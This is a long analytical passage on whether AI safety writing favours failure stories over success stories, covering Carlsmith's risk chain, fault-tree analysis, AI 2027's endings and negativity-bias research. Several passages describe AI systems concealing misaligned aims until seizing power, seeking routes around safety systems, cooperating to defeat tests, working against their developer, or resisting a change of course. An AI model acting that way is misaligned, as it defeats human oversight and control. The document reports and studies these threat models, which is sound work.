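| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

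Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In a chain like this, people have several chances to stop the catastrophe. Carlsmith expects some early failures to prompt recalls, laws and international agreements. He notes that accidents at nuclear plants led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, and that people have largely left human cloning alone. These encouraging cases help balance Soares's very discouraging example of the pandemic, but neither writer surveys how societies respond to new dangers in general.

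Carlsmith notes that people tend to avoid very high probabilities, so an argument with more steps will usually come out less likely, whether or not it should. People may also fail to imagine properly what the world would be like once the earlier steps had happened. And a catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises were false, so his figure is a lower bound. But he also points out that an argument with very few steps can obscure things that do have to happen.

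In an appendix, he reverses a shorter version of the argument and asks how people might avoid this catastrophe. They might be unable to build such systems by 2070 (35%). If they can build them, safe ones might not be much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive (65%). If safe ones are much harder, the dangerous ones might still not disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (80%). Any one of the three is enough, and together they give a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe, which matches the 5% risk. The same estimates fit both versions because when a disaster needs several things to happen, preventing any one of them prevents the disaster.

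Part of the apparent conflict with Soares comes from scope. Carlsmith examines one kind of catastrophe and says explicitly that there are others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two chains of events leading to catastrophe, both involving a takeover by a powerful AI. In the first, the AI is misaligned. In the second, it is aligned, but catastrophe follows anyway, for example because rapid growth severely damages the climate and the AI resists a change of course. Total risk is the chance that at least one such chain occurs in full.

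Ten chains as likely as Carlsmith's original one would bring the risk back to 40% if they were independent. But all of them begin with the same step, someone building very powerful AI. If that step had Carlsmith's probability of 65% and the chains were otherwise independent, the total would still be about 36%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's low figure for one danger should therefore want to know how many others there are.

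The remaining disagreement is about what happens if nobody does anything exceptional. Soares thinks the world is already on course for ruin and that many unusual things must happen to change that, while Carlsmith thinks several things would have to go wrong before ruin came about.

Success can be disjunctive as well. If the world had three independent routes to a good outcome and each had a 30% chance of working, at least one would work with probability

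1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Correlation hurts here, as it does with layers of protection. If all three routes depended on an agreement between the United States and China, for instance, they might fail together, and the chance could fall towards 30%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat survival in this way in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then classify the most likely "survival stories", in which humanity survives into the far future. For example, progress might stall before AI becomes extremely powerful, or people might find a way to live safely with extremely powerful AI. These stories don't need to be as detailed as *AI 2040*, but they require people who are confident of survival to say which premise they reject and why.

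### What engineers gain from studying failure

Safety engineers have concentrated on failure for decades, which might seem to confirm the coverage argument. One of their two main methods, failure modes and effects analysis, starts with a part that might fail and works forward to the consequences. The other, fault tree analysis, starts with an unwanted event, such as the loss of a spacecraft, and works backward through the combinations of faults that could cause it.

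*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains why NASA's engineers should analyse failure rather than success. One reason is that people agree more easily about whether an aircraft has crashed than about whether it is a good aircraft. Another is that when failures are rare, engineers can add their probabilities to estimate the chance of at least one failure, with hardly any error. Ten independent failures at 0.1% each add up to 1%, and the exact answer is 0.996%. Adding is much less accurate for the sort of risks that AI safety writers discuss, since ten independent failures at 5% each add up to 50%, while the exact answer is about 40%.

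Their other reason is that, in practice, there are generally more ways to succeed than to fail, so the list of failures is shorter. Engineers studying the Minuteman missile needed only three fault trees, one each for an unintended programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. An analysis based on success can require several hundred models to cover the various definitions of success.

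MIRI emphasises failure for the opposite reason, that the ways to fail vastly outnumber the ways to succeed. Both could be right about their own subject. The Minuteman engineers had a missile design that specified what each part should do, and a failure was a departure from that design. Nobody has a comparable design for getting the world safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Engineers usually describe success first, in drawings and specifications, and then use failure analysis to test that description. AI safety writers who cite engineers as a precedent have adopted the failure analysis without having a design to test.

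Engineers don't aim for complete coverage either. Stamatelatos and colleagues stress that a fault tree includes only faults that are relevant to one particular event and that the analyst considers realistic. They add that often only 10% to 20% of the basic faults contribute significantly to the risk. Engineers can therefore use a good analysis to decide which faults need less attention. AI safety writers can't yet do this with much confidence, because they lack failure rates for the events they describe. They could still say more often which of their scenarios matter most, as Barak does with the hot mess.

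A fault tree also describes success in a limited way. Suppose a system fails when parts A and B both fail, or when parts A and C both fail. Engineers can convert the fault tree into a success tree, which identifies the minimal sets of faults they need to prevent. Here they can prevent either the fault in A or the faults in both B and C. Preventing the fault in A rules out both system failures, which is easy to miss when the two are described separately.

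The comparison with engineering has one serious limit, which favours the people who want more coverage of failures. A capable AI system that seeks power might look for a way around the safety system, which a valve doesn't do. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread. If people closed nine of the AI system's ten routes, it could take the tenth, so the total risk might hardly fall. Computer security already has to deal with attackers who search for such routes, and MIRI cites its long record of robust software lagging far behind ordinary software. An overlooked route matters a great deal in these cases, but less in Christiano's "whimper", in which nobody is searching for one.

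Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, objects to the focus on failure even within engineering. His 2014 book *Safety-I and Safety-II* contrasts the usual approach, Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right. Hollnagel argues that people keep complicated systems running by constantly adjusting to circumstances, and that these adjustments occasionally contribute to accidents. Investigators who study only the accident miss the thousands of adjustments that worked.

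Accidents also affect what gets studied. The American nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment, which includes fault trees, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an estimate of the odds of a successful Moon mission early in the Apollo programme was so low that it discouraged NASA from making such calculations. The agency relied on qualitative methods until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The same thing happens with AI on a smaller scale. People are probably more likely to write a report about an AI agent that breaks into a computer it was told to leave alone than about one that finishes its work without incident.

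Under Safety-II, AI researchers would ask why most deployments go well, which checks catch mistakes, and what people do when a model behaves oddly. Barak values the wide release of models partly because it has improved understanding of their risks. Carlsmith observes that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and it would be useful to know what people did right to limit their spread.

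But ordinary good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety in an AI system than in a factory. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because seizing power too early would risk detection. Researchers studying why things usually go right would then mistake the system's patience for reliability. Hollnagel's approach is a sensible addition for present AI systems and the institutions around them, but it can't replace looking for failures in systems that may be concealing their aims.

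### Why one success story isn't enough

The coverage argument is a good reason to write many failure stories, but not a reason to write few success stories. Only one route has to work, but nobody knows in advance which one will, so people need several descriptions to compare the routes and choose. Wei Dai's list was useful for this because it showed that one route needs a large lead over competitors and another needs a treaty.

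Success stories are even more valuable in Soares's version, because people need more guidance when fewer routes lead to success. His three groups of requirements already outline a success story, since each one names something that somebody would have to do. But he doesn't say who would do it or how, and many other lists of what must go right omit this too.

The coverage argument may indirectly explain some of the scarcity. A success story for the whole transition has to deal with every serious failure story, so it takes more work than any one of them and gives critics more to attack. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has the same problem on a smaller scale. This helps explain why there are fewer success stories, but not why so many people who write detailed threat models stop before saying which steps they would block and in what order.

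Barak's point about remedies is another reason to keep going. If the remedy for one danger can worsen another, remedies devised separately for each failure story may undermine one another, and the only way to find out is to combine them and work through the results. *AI 2040* tries to do that. Barak had worried that a pause in AI development would concentrate power, and he was pleasantly surprised that the plan it lays out for delaying superintelligence also calls for open research and wide access to AI.

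## Is success harder to describe than disaster?

One team has written both kinds of story from the same starting point and found success harder. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with two endings. The team wrote it one period at a time, letting each follow from the last, until they reached an ending, then scrapped everything and did it again. They weren't aiming for any particular outcome, and the one they reached was an AI takeover. They then wrote a more hopeful branch, which took several more attempts. They say in a footnote that it was "overall more difficult" because this time they were trying to reach a good outcome from a bad situation.

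The two endings separate in late 2027. By then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4 doing AI research, and discovers that Agent-4 is working against it. In one ending OpenBrain carries on and builds a superintelligent successor, and people eventually lose control. In the other it slows down to build something safer. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* reproduces the passage explaining how. AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the programming, because human researchers would need many years to do the work alone. The staff don't fully trust these systems, so they read the experiment reports and safety cases themselves and argue about what to do next. The first new system, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but the staff can control it because it reasons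 in English they can follow.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a reviewer on MIRI's website admired the scenario but called its takeover ending "the only realistic path presented" and thought the hopeful ending contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues might not object much. In a note to the hopeful ending, they describe it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles. They say it isn't a plan anyone should aim for.

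When a reader asked for a good ending built from actions the team did recommend, a team member replied that they had tried to write one. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding serious misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty, enforce it through controls on computing power, and take between one and twenty years to solve alignment. A large share of humanity then votes on what the final system should do. The team gave up on this ending because they couldn't make it feel realistic. The reader answered that real events can also seem unrealistic in advance, since nobody would have taken seriously a forecast that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave.

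The group's later *AI 2040* has a treaty and a long delay, like the abandoned ending, but it is easier to write because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Someone recommending a plan has to show that it would work if people followed it, while a forecaster also has to show that people will follow it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

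The strength of this comparison depends on where the scenario starts. Kokotajlo and colleagues began with companies and countries racing each other, so disaster followed if everyone kept doing what they were already doing. If they had assumed that alignment is easy and that the great powers trust each other, they would have had to contrive the disaster. Success is therefore harder to write partly because the writer thinks it less likely. That alone could explain a lack of success stories from someone as pessimistic as Soares, but not why people with Christiano's more moderate expectations have written so few.

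### Six scenarios and their authors' doubts

*What success looks like* (2022) responded to Karnofsky's remark that realistic best-case visions were largely missing. It sketches six scenarios and lists concerns about each.

In the first scenario, alignment is much easier than expected. Models understand human values better as they improve, they don't develop strong tendencies to seek influence, and researchers can inspect their important parts. The writers point out that powerful parties often treat weaker ones well for simple reasons. Parents care for children because evolution favoured those who did, and governments serve citizens who can vote them out. Perhaps something equally simple would work for AI. The writers would like this to be true but think it unlikely, because the analogies are weak and a few market failures don't usually end in catastrophe, whereas one unaligned AI could.

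The second scenario relies on combining many imperfect safeguards. Companies test their models extensively, separate teams look for faults, and regulators use AI to monitor the effects on society. A model sometimes fools several tests, but never all of them. The writers find this more plausible than easy alignment, but they worry that the safeguards won't keep up with more intelligent systems, that several AI systems will cooperate to defeat them, or that someone will deliberately use AI to cause harm.

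In the third scenario, an accident saves the world. A financial firm's AI exploits a loophole and causes an unprecedented stock market crash, and hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs. Governments respond with strict vetting of advanced systems, which gives alignment researchers more time, money and colleagues. The scenario is modeled on nuclear power, which governments regulated heavily after several accidents. The writers consider it somewhat unlikely, though more likely than the first two, because AI is so useful that they don't expect governments to regulate it jointly and well. A commenter doubted that an accident would have this effect, arguing that other countries might just be angry with the one responsible and fix the particular weakness, and that new rules for AI in finance wouldn't stop anyone from building larger language models.

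In the fourth scenario, nobody solves alignment, but the first AI powerful enough to transform society happens to be fairly well aligned. Its operators use it to work out how to align later systems. This requires luck and a way to prevent everyone else from deploying an unaligned system.

The last two scenarios depend on governments. In one, the United States and China lead an agreement to prevent hasty or secret development, with inspections like those for nuclear material, until international projects build an aligned system. That works only if all the relevant powers are willing to cooperate and can restrain anyone who isn't. In the other, a single government runs something like the Apollo programme for AI. It gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety, and offers rivals access to its technology if they stop developing their own. The writers doubt that a country could get so far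 ahead or that others could judge its lead accurately, and they add that it might use the lead badly. (They considered one further scenario but left it out, partly for fear of harming their community's reputation.)

They don't call any of the six likely. That is less discouraging than it sounds. If each had a 10% chance and no two could happen together, one of them would still happen 60% of the time. But these are outlines, and every detail that a writer adds makes a story less probable. A scenario with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of

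0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. Details also give critics something definite to attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues accepted this cost because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. The five writers in 2022 mostly avoided it by staying brief, and their scenarios have large gaps as a result.

### What easy alignment leaves unanswered

Easy alignment sounds like the most comfortable of the six scenarios, so it is a good one to examine for gaps. Commenters on the post raised several of the questions below, and others follow from the scenario itself.

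- Who controls the aligned system, and can anybody overrule them?
- What happens if the first people to build one want to use it against everyone else?
- If they mean well, what should they do with it?
- How does anyone know that the system is aligned, rather than that it has looked aligned so far?
- What prevents someone from building an unaligned system later, whether deliberately or because it is cheaper?
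- How do aligned systems with different owners treat one another?

Who controls AI matters more as alignment gets easier, because a perfectly aligned system would also serve a would-be dictator. The commenter who asked about bad actors thought AI companies had little idea what they should do even if they solved the technical problem, and that a full success story should include an answer. One of the writers agreed that the criticism was fair. The writers had decided not to address every problem with every approach because doing so would have made the post much longer.

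### Do readers go easier on failure stories?

Failure stories are open to similar questions. Christiano doesn't say which systems fail first in his "bang", or what the military does about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. They say that their forecast is much less well supported after 2026, and that the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Both endings come after 2026, so the details of the takeover are hardly better supported than those of the rescue. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers hold success stories to a higher standard, but they probably do, at least when they already expect disaster.

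It is reasonable to treat failure and success stories somewhat differently, because people use them for different purposes. A failure story can serve as a warning if it shows that a certain kind of disaster could happen. If one step is wrong, another may replace it, and the warning still holds. A success story meant to be followed as a plan is more fragile, because one missing step can ruin it, and a hostile AI system might look for that missing step.

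However, a writer who uses a failure story to argue that ruin is nearly certain needs to defend its steps as carefully as someone proposing a plan. A writer who only wants to show that survival is possible doesn't have to answer all six questions about easy alignment. "Alignment turns out to be easy" is a claim about how the world might be, not a plan anyone could adopt, and it should be held to the same standard as the claim that training tends to produce systems that seek power. Much of the apparent weakness of success stories comes from reading possibilities as plans.

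Writers can also reduce the drawbacks of detail by offering several scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five, which differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one actor or many are in the lead. Each has its own list of assumptions and splits into two paths, making ten endings. A reader who rejects one assumption can see which endings depend on it and keep the others.

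### When does a success story end?

Extinction gives a failure story an obvious ending. A reader commenting on *What success looks like* remarked that if everyone is dead, they are likely to stay dead, but that a truly stable success is harder to picture. One aligned system doesn't necessarily stop somebody else from building an unaligned one, and if it is powerful enough to do so, its own power becomes a worry.

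One of the five writers replied that the question deserved its own post. This writer expected a mixture of approaches that never feels fully stable, rather like nuclear weapons today "but on steroids", with norms and inspections that a small disturbance could still undo. Real stability would probably require either very tough governance, such as preventing all but one actor from building AGI, or enough trust for rival powers to build it together. The writer saw no realistic scenario more stable than today's situation with nuclear weapons.

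Another commenter thought it would be enough to keep AI aligned for 50 to 100 years and deal with later problems when they came. Even that is demanding. If the world has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it gets through a century with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. At 0.1% a year, the chance rises to about 90%, but it keeps falling as the centuries go on.

A success story can get round this without a perfectly stable ending. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade. The chance of never having a catastrophe is then about 82%, however long the future lasts, because most of the danger comes in the first few decades. So a writer could reasonably stop when the risk is low and falling, provided they explain why it will keep falling. None of the six scenarios includes much of this explanation. The second comes closest, because in it people improve their safeguards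 faster than AI systems learn to get past them.

Not every failure is stable either. A financial crash is recoverable, and in the third scenario it leads to success. Extinction makes it easy to end a story, but people who write about gradual loss of control also have to explain why nobody ever regains it.

### Agreeing on a good world

The world after success is also hard to describe because people want different things. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, people "converge more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing". Nearly all value systems condemn mass suffering, extinction and permanent loss of power, but a positive vision requires choices on which people disagree deeply. NASA's handbook on fault trees makes the same observation about aircraft.

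The survey groups existing visions into five rough clusters. They overlap, and people could combine several of them.

| Cluster | The world it describes | What has to be true | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI creates so much wealth that cooperation pays better than conflict | Defence is cheaper than attack, and nobody gains a decisive advantage first | What prevents a last scramble for position before the wealth arrives |
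| Liberal pluralism | Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone can leave | Leaving stays possible even when some parties are vastly more capable | Who enforces the right to leave |
| Waypoint futures | People keep their options open and put off permanent choices | Learning more is worth the delay | Who decides when the reflection is finished |
| Cosmic bargains | Humanity keeps a limited share of the universe in a deal with AI successors | Humanity has something to bargain with, or the AI systems choose to be generous | How people could trust the deal |
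| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want on reflection and brings it about | AI can do this without distorting what people want | How to check the result, and whose preferences count |

Much of the disagreement between supporters of these visions comes from what they fear most and what they believe about moral truth. People who mainly fear catastrophic misuse will accept more concentrated power, while those who fear a permanent tyranny will want power spread out. Someone who thinks a clever enough reasoner could discover moral truth has less to fear from letting one AI system work out humanity's values. These disputes are partly factual, so more evidence could narrow them.

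Agreement about disaster isn't complete either. The survey leaves out visions in which humanity hands the future to flourishing AI successors, because whether they are positive at all is so controversial. A few people see that outcome as a kind of generational succession, while most would see it as a catastrophe. People also agree easily about good outcomes when these are described in general terms. Nearly all AI executives mention curing diseases, cheap energy and better education, and hardly anyone objects. People start to disagree over questions this list doesn't settle, such as who governs and who gets the things that wealth can't multiply, like status.

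William MacAskill, a philosopher who studies how the long-term future could go well, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that a really good future is a narrow target even in a world of abundance. If that is right, vague agreement about prosperity will probably not be enough to reach it.

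A success story in AI safety describes how people avoid disaster, a goal nearly everyone shares. People with opposite ideas of the good life could endorse the same treaty or the same test for dangerous systems, so disagreement about the ideal world is a weak reason for not writing success stories.

*Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most positive visions describe a stable end state and skip the dangerous period before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the means of cooperation are incomplete and it is unsettled who will hold power. Choices in that period determine which future people get, so the visions leave out what readers could most readily act on. The survey attributes this omission to the transition being extremely hard to reason about. A writer can describe cooperation in a world of abundance using fairly simple economics, but to describe the years before it, they have to account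 for governments, companies and AI systems that are all changing at once.

### Why utopias put people off

Readers may dislike the world a writer describes even if they share the writer's values. In December 1943 George Orwell published the essay "Can Socialists Be Happy?" in the weekly *Tribune*, under the name John Freeman. He argued that people can't describe happiness except by contrast. The poor Cratchit family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. H. G. Wells imagined a future without war, poverty, disease or overwork. Orwell admitted that everybody wants to abolish those things, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in that future. Preachers can terrify a congregation with Hell but fall back on words like "bliss" to describe Heaven. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means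 not having toothache.

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky writes that utopias seem to sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to portray many ways of life at once, and alien because they are too far from what readers know. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and learning. Each detail sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, yet he can't help picturing fake smiles and half-hearted tennis.

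Karnofsky also tried to measure how appealing people find descriptions of utopia. He collected utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged 4 out of 5. The best-scoring description emphasised freedom, with everyone wealthy enough to do whatever they liked. One built around government scored very badly, although most respondents leaned left. Karnofsky allows that the exercise may have been "pretty goofy", and the evidence is modest. An average below 4 doesn't mean that people were repelled, and a paragraph in a survey is a poor substitute for a novel.

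The result fits his more general point that writers face an awkward choice. If they stress freedom and don't describe daily life, readers can imagine what they like, but the picture isn't vivid enough to move anyone. Adding details makes it seem dull and uniform again. Karnofsky thinks the problem lies in describing utopia rather than in the idea itself, and he proposes a way around it in *Visualizing Utopia*. He notes that today's world would probably have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago.

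These arguments are about positive visions, and they are much weaker against success stories. A story about people escaping a catastrophe has plenty of conflict, and it offers relief, which is the kind of happiness Orwell thought writers could describe. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, for example, has a treacherous machine, a divided company and an international rivalry. Treaties and inspections are less exciting, as the reader who asked for a recommended ending conceded, but novelists and historians have often made dull negotiations interesting.

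### Aiming for a waypoint

Orwell's own solution was for socialists to know which direction to move in and leave the details open, much as people in wartime could work for peace without being able to say exactly what a peaceful world would be like. Several recent writers on AI similarly describe conditions or processes that should lead to good results, rather than a final state.

The most explicit version is Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill. A viatopia is a society that hasn't reached its final form but is well placed to end up close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. MacAskill compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. He rejects utopianism because past generations have been confident about the ideal society but wrong. He also rejects solving the most urgent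 problems one by one, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once and people will need a way to rank them. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

A footnote to the forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with a 55% chance of the first and a 45% chance of the second has an expected value of 55 and qualifies, but a society certain to reach an outcome worth 45 does not. The formal definition therefore allows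 a large risk of extinction, and most of the reassurance comes from the informal list.

Some commenters on the forum weren't convinced. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. This is partly because people can agree more easily that avoiding war would be useful than on what a perfect society would do with peace. But that answer works less well for the more ambitious items. Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society can't simply arrange for the better ones to win. He thought that would take a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophical questions, and that the breakthrough would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept.

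Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't cover concentrated power or wealth. This matters because a process that looks neutral can still have a terrible outcome. Another commenter, Simon, suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to a good future. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has worked with MacAskill, replied that standard economic theory guarantees only that nobody in such a market could gain without somebody else losing. An outcome could be efficient in this sense even if one person had everything and eight billion lived in misery. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

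Viatopia avoids the dispute over what the ideal world would be, and it is too abstract to sound unappealing, but the transition is still hard to describe. A viatopia already has very low catastrophic risk, and a success story would have to explain how the world achieved that. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, but he doesn't answer, and Tristan Katz objected that the priority should surely be delay. MacAskill said that later essays would discuss what viatopia might look like concretely, but Forethought's list of his articles, which runs to April 2026, has no later one with the word in its title. The list does include several on how countries might build AGI together and govern the period of rapid progress, which come much closer to describing how to reach viatopia.

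## Is the tilt a negativity bias or a fair response to the stakes?

Negativity bias is the tendency to notice, remember and pass on bad things more than equally strong good ones. If AI safety writers have this bias, they would write more failure stories than success stories even if both were equally easy to write and equally useful. The rival explanation is that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a delay in getting AI's benefits, so writers are right to spend more time on the catastrophe.

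A negativity bias could affect the writing at three points. Writers may think of dangers more readily than ways to avoid them. They may think of both but publish only the dangers. Readers may prefer the gloomier texts and share those. Psychologists have evidence on all three, but it comes mostly from students, shoppers and visitors to a news website, and none of the studies described here tested people who write about AI.

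### What comes to mind

*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) reviewed research on emotions, relationships, learning and many other topics, and concluded that bad events affect people more than good events of the same type. In one diary study it describes, people felt worse the day after a bad day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next day.

Baumeister and his colleagues chose breadth over rigour. They couldn't search systematically for words like "good" and "bad", so they emailed the members of a psychological society and used the roughly 100 replies as a starting point. This method makes it easy to collect examples that fit a thesis, but they also looked for exceptions and found hardly any. In a later interview, published by the British Psychological Society as *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Baumeister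 said that several researchers had told him they wanted to find an exception, but none had turned up.

Another weakness of the evidence for a negativity bias is that the good and bad events being compared are often not equally large. Baumeister and colleagues cite a study of lottery winners and people who had been paralysed in accidents about a year earlier. The winners were no happier than anyone else, while the accident victims were less happy. But Baumeister and colleagues concede that nobody can show that winning a lottery is as good as paralysis is bad. Money allows a fairer test, and people do mind losing $50 more than they enjoy gaining $50 (loss aversion). No such scale exists for comparing human extinction with a flourishing future, so a writer who thinks more about extinction may just be responding to the larger event.

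Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, divide the bias into four forms.

- **Potency.** A bad event has a stronger effect than a good event of the same objective size.
- **Steeper gradients.** As an event gets closer, a bad one becomes more unpleasant faster than a good one becomes more pleasant.
- **Dominance.** A mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. If doing both still leaves them unhappy, the loss dominates.
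- **Differentiation.** People draw finer distinctions among bad things and have a richer vocabulary for them.

Differentiation is the most relevant to which scenarios writers think of. Someone who can tell a dozen kinds of catastrophe apart may think of every good outcome as simply "alignment works", and so have twelve failure stories and one success story. Dominance could make a success story with one frightening step seem like a failure story. Both are guesses, since Rozin and Royzman reviewed research on topics such as food, money and impressions of other people, not future scenarios. They also call the evidence for steeper gradients minimal.

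People also have positive biases. For example, they use positive words more often than negative ones and tend to view the world positively. Rozin and Royzman endorse the explanation that bad events are rare but urgent, so it makes sense to expect good things while watching for bad ones. A person with a normal negativity bias may therefore be optimistic about the future, so the bias alone can't explain why anyone expects a catastrophe.

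### What writers choose to publish

Psychology journals have had a similar imbalance. Baumeister and colleagues cite a 1985 count of more than 17,000 articles, in which 69% of the coverage dealt with negative subjects and 31% with positive ones. That ratio of 2.2 to 1 is close to the two or three to one between failure and success tags on LessWrong. The two counts measured different things, but their similarity makes the LessWrong figure look less peculiar to AI.

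Baumeister and colleagues suggest that early psychologists focused on bad things because their measures were crude, so they needed large effects to publish anything, and bad things produce larger effects. They doubt that the reason was misanthropy. AI safety writers may have a similar practical reason to focus on failure, because a failure story can be complete after describing one path to disaster.

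AI safety writers might also look cleverer if they are negative. "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983), by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, reports two experiments on how people see critics. She made positive and negative versions of book reviews from *The New York Times*, keeping them otherwise equivalent. According to an account excerpted by The Dish (2014), 55 students read excerpts from two reviews by the same anonymous reviewer and judged the reviewer's intelligence. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter, "by a lot" in Amabile's words, but also less warm and more cruel.

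Justin Berg, in a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), connects this with Amabile's earlier work with Ann Glazebrook. Amabile and Glazebrook found that people gave harsher evaluations when experimenters made them feel insecure about their intellect, or when they expected an audience of higher status. If harshness also makes people look intelligent, insecure critics have a reason to judge ideas harshly whether or not they are bad.

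In AI safety, the closest parallel to a book review is a comment that finds faults in somebody else's success story, since a failure story isn't a review. A writer who expects such comments may decide not to publish. But some of the faults will be real, and the experiments with book reviews can't show how often that happens.

Later research casts doubt on how general the effect is. Kim and Goodman's working paper *Are Critics More Credible?* (2023) reports twelve studies of consumer reviews, in nearly all of which people found negative reviewers less credible. In one, 347 students rated the credibility of someone reviewing a blender at an average of 3.60 if the review gave one star and 4.31 if it gave five. Amabile's own abstract, reposted on Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, also mentions earlier studies with apparently contradictory results.

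Kim and Goodman think this happens because shoppers expect praise and distrust anyone who departs from it. They tested this with things people expect to be good, such as chocolates, and things people expect to be bad, such as public parking. For the first kind, negative reviewers scored 3.94 and positive ones 4.61. For the second kind, the scores were nearly equal, at 4.21 and 4.24. If AI safety readers expect gloom, these results suggest that they would find a gloomy writer about as credible as a hopeful one. However, Amabile's students were judging the intelligence of professional critics, so both findings could be correct.

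Berg also describes his own research on circuses, in which he asked performers who create new acts, and managers who choose among them, to predict which acts audiences would like. The managers judged the acts more harshly, but their predictions were no better than an ordinary person's. The creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately, though they overrated their own. Harshness may not have caused the managers' errors, since the two groups also had different jobs. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more pessimistic readers of a success story understand it better.

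In at least one known case, AI writers discarded a success story. The *AI 2027* team abandoned an ending with a treaty because they thought it was unrealistic. That may have been good judgement, or they may have demanded more realism from the hopeful ending than from the takeover. Somebody would have to compare the drafts to find out.

### What readers click on and share

The best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that became popular in the 2010s by testing its headlines. Editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 variants. Dropping experiments that didn't vary the headline and merging duplicates left 53,699 headlines from 12,448 experiments. The researchers settled their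 hypotheses and methods on a separate sample before seeing this data, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the result.

Each negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click rate by 2.3%. Each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. On average 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, and one more negative word would raise that to about

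1.39% × 1.023 ≈ 1.42%

or three extra clicks for every 10,000 views. If every further word had the same effect, it would take about 30 negative words to double the clicks, which is twice as many words as the average headline has. An effect this small is valuable to a website with millions of visitors, but it couldn't do much to produce a ratio of two or three to one in what people write.

The experiments also compared different wordings of one story, so they can't show whether people would rather read about a disaster or a rescue. The results varied by emotion. Robertson and colleagues expected words associated with fear to attract clicks, but those words slightly reduced clicks. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. AI failure stories are usually more frightening than sad, so it isn't clear from these findings that they would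 attract more clicks.

After Robertson and colleagues published, Matias (2024), who had helped create the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its tests might not have been properly random. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a web cache had probably shown everyone the same version of a page for a while, then switched to another. Robertson's team repeated the analysis without the suspect tests and got nearly identical results. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* had also found, across 24,333 pairs of headlines, that negative emotion words increased clicks, and its results were nearly identical without those tests too. Both studies used the same archive, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the effect holds on other websites.

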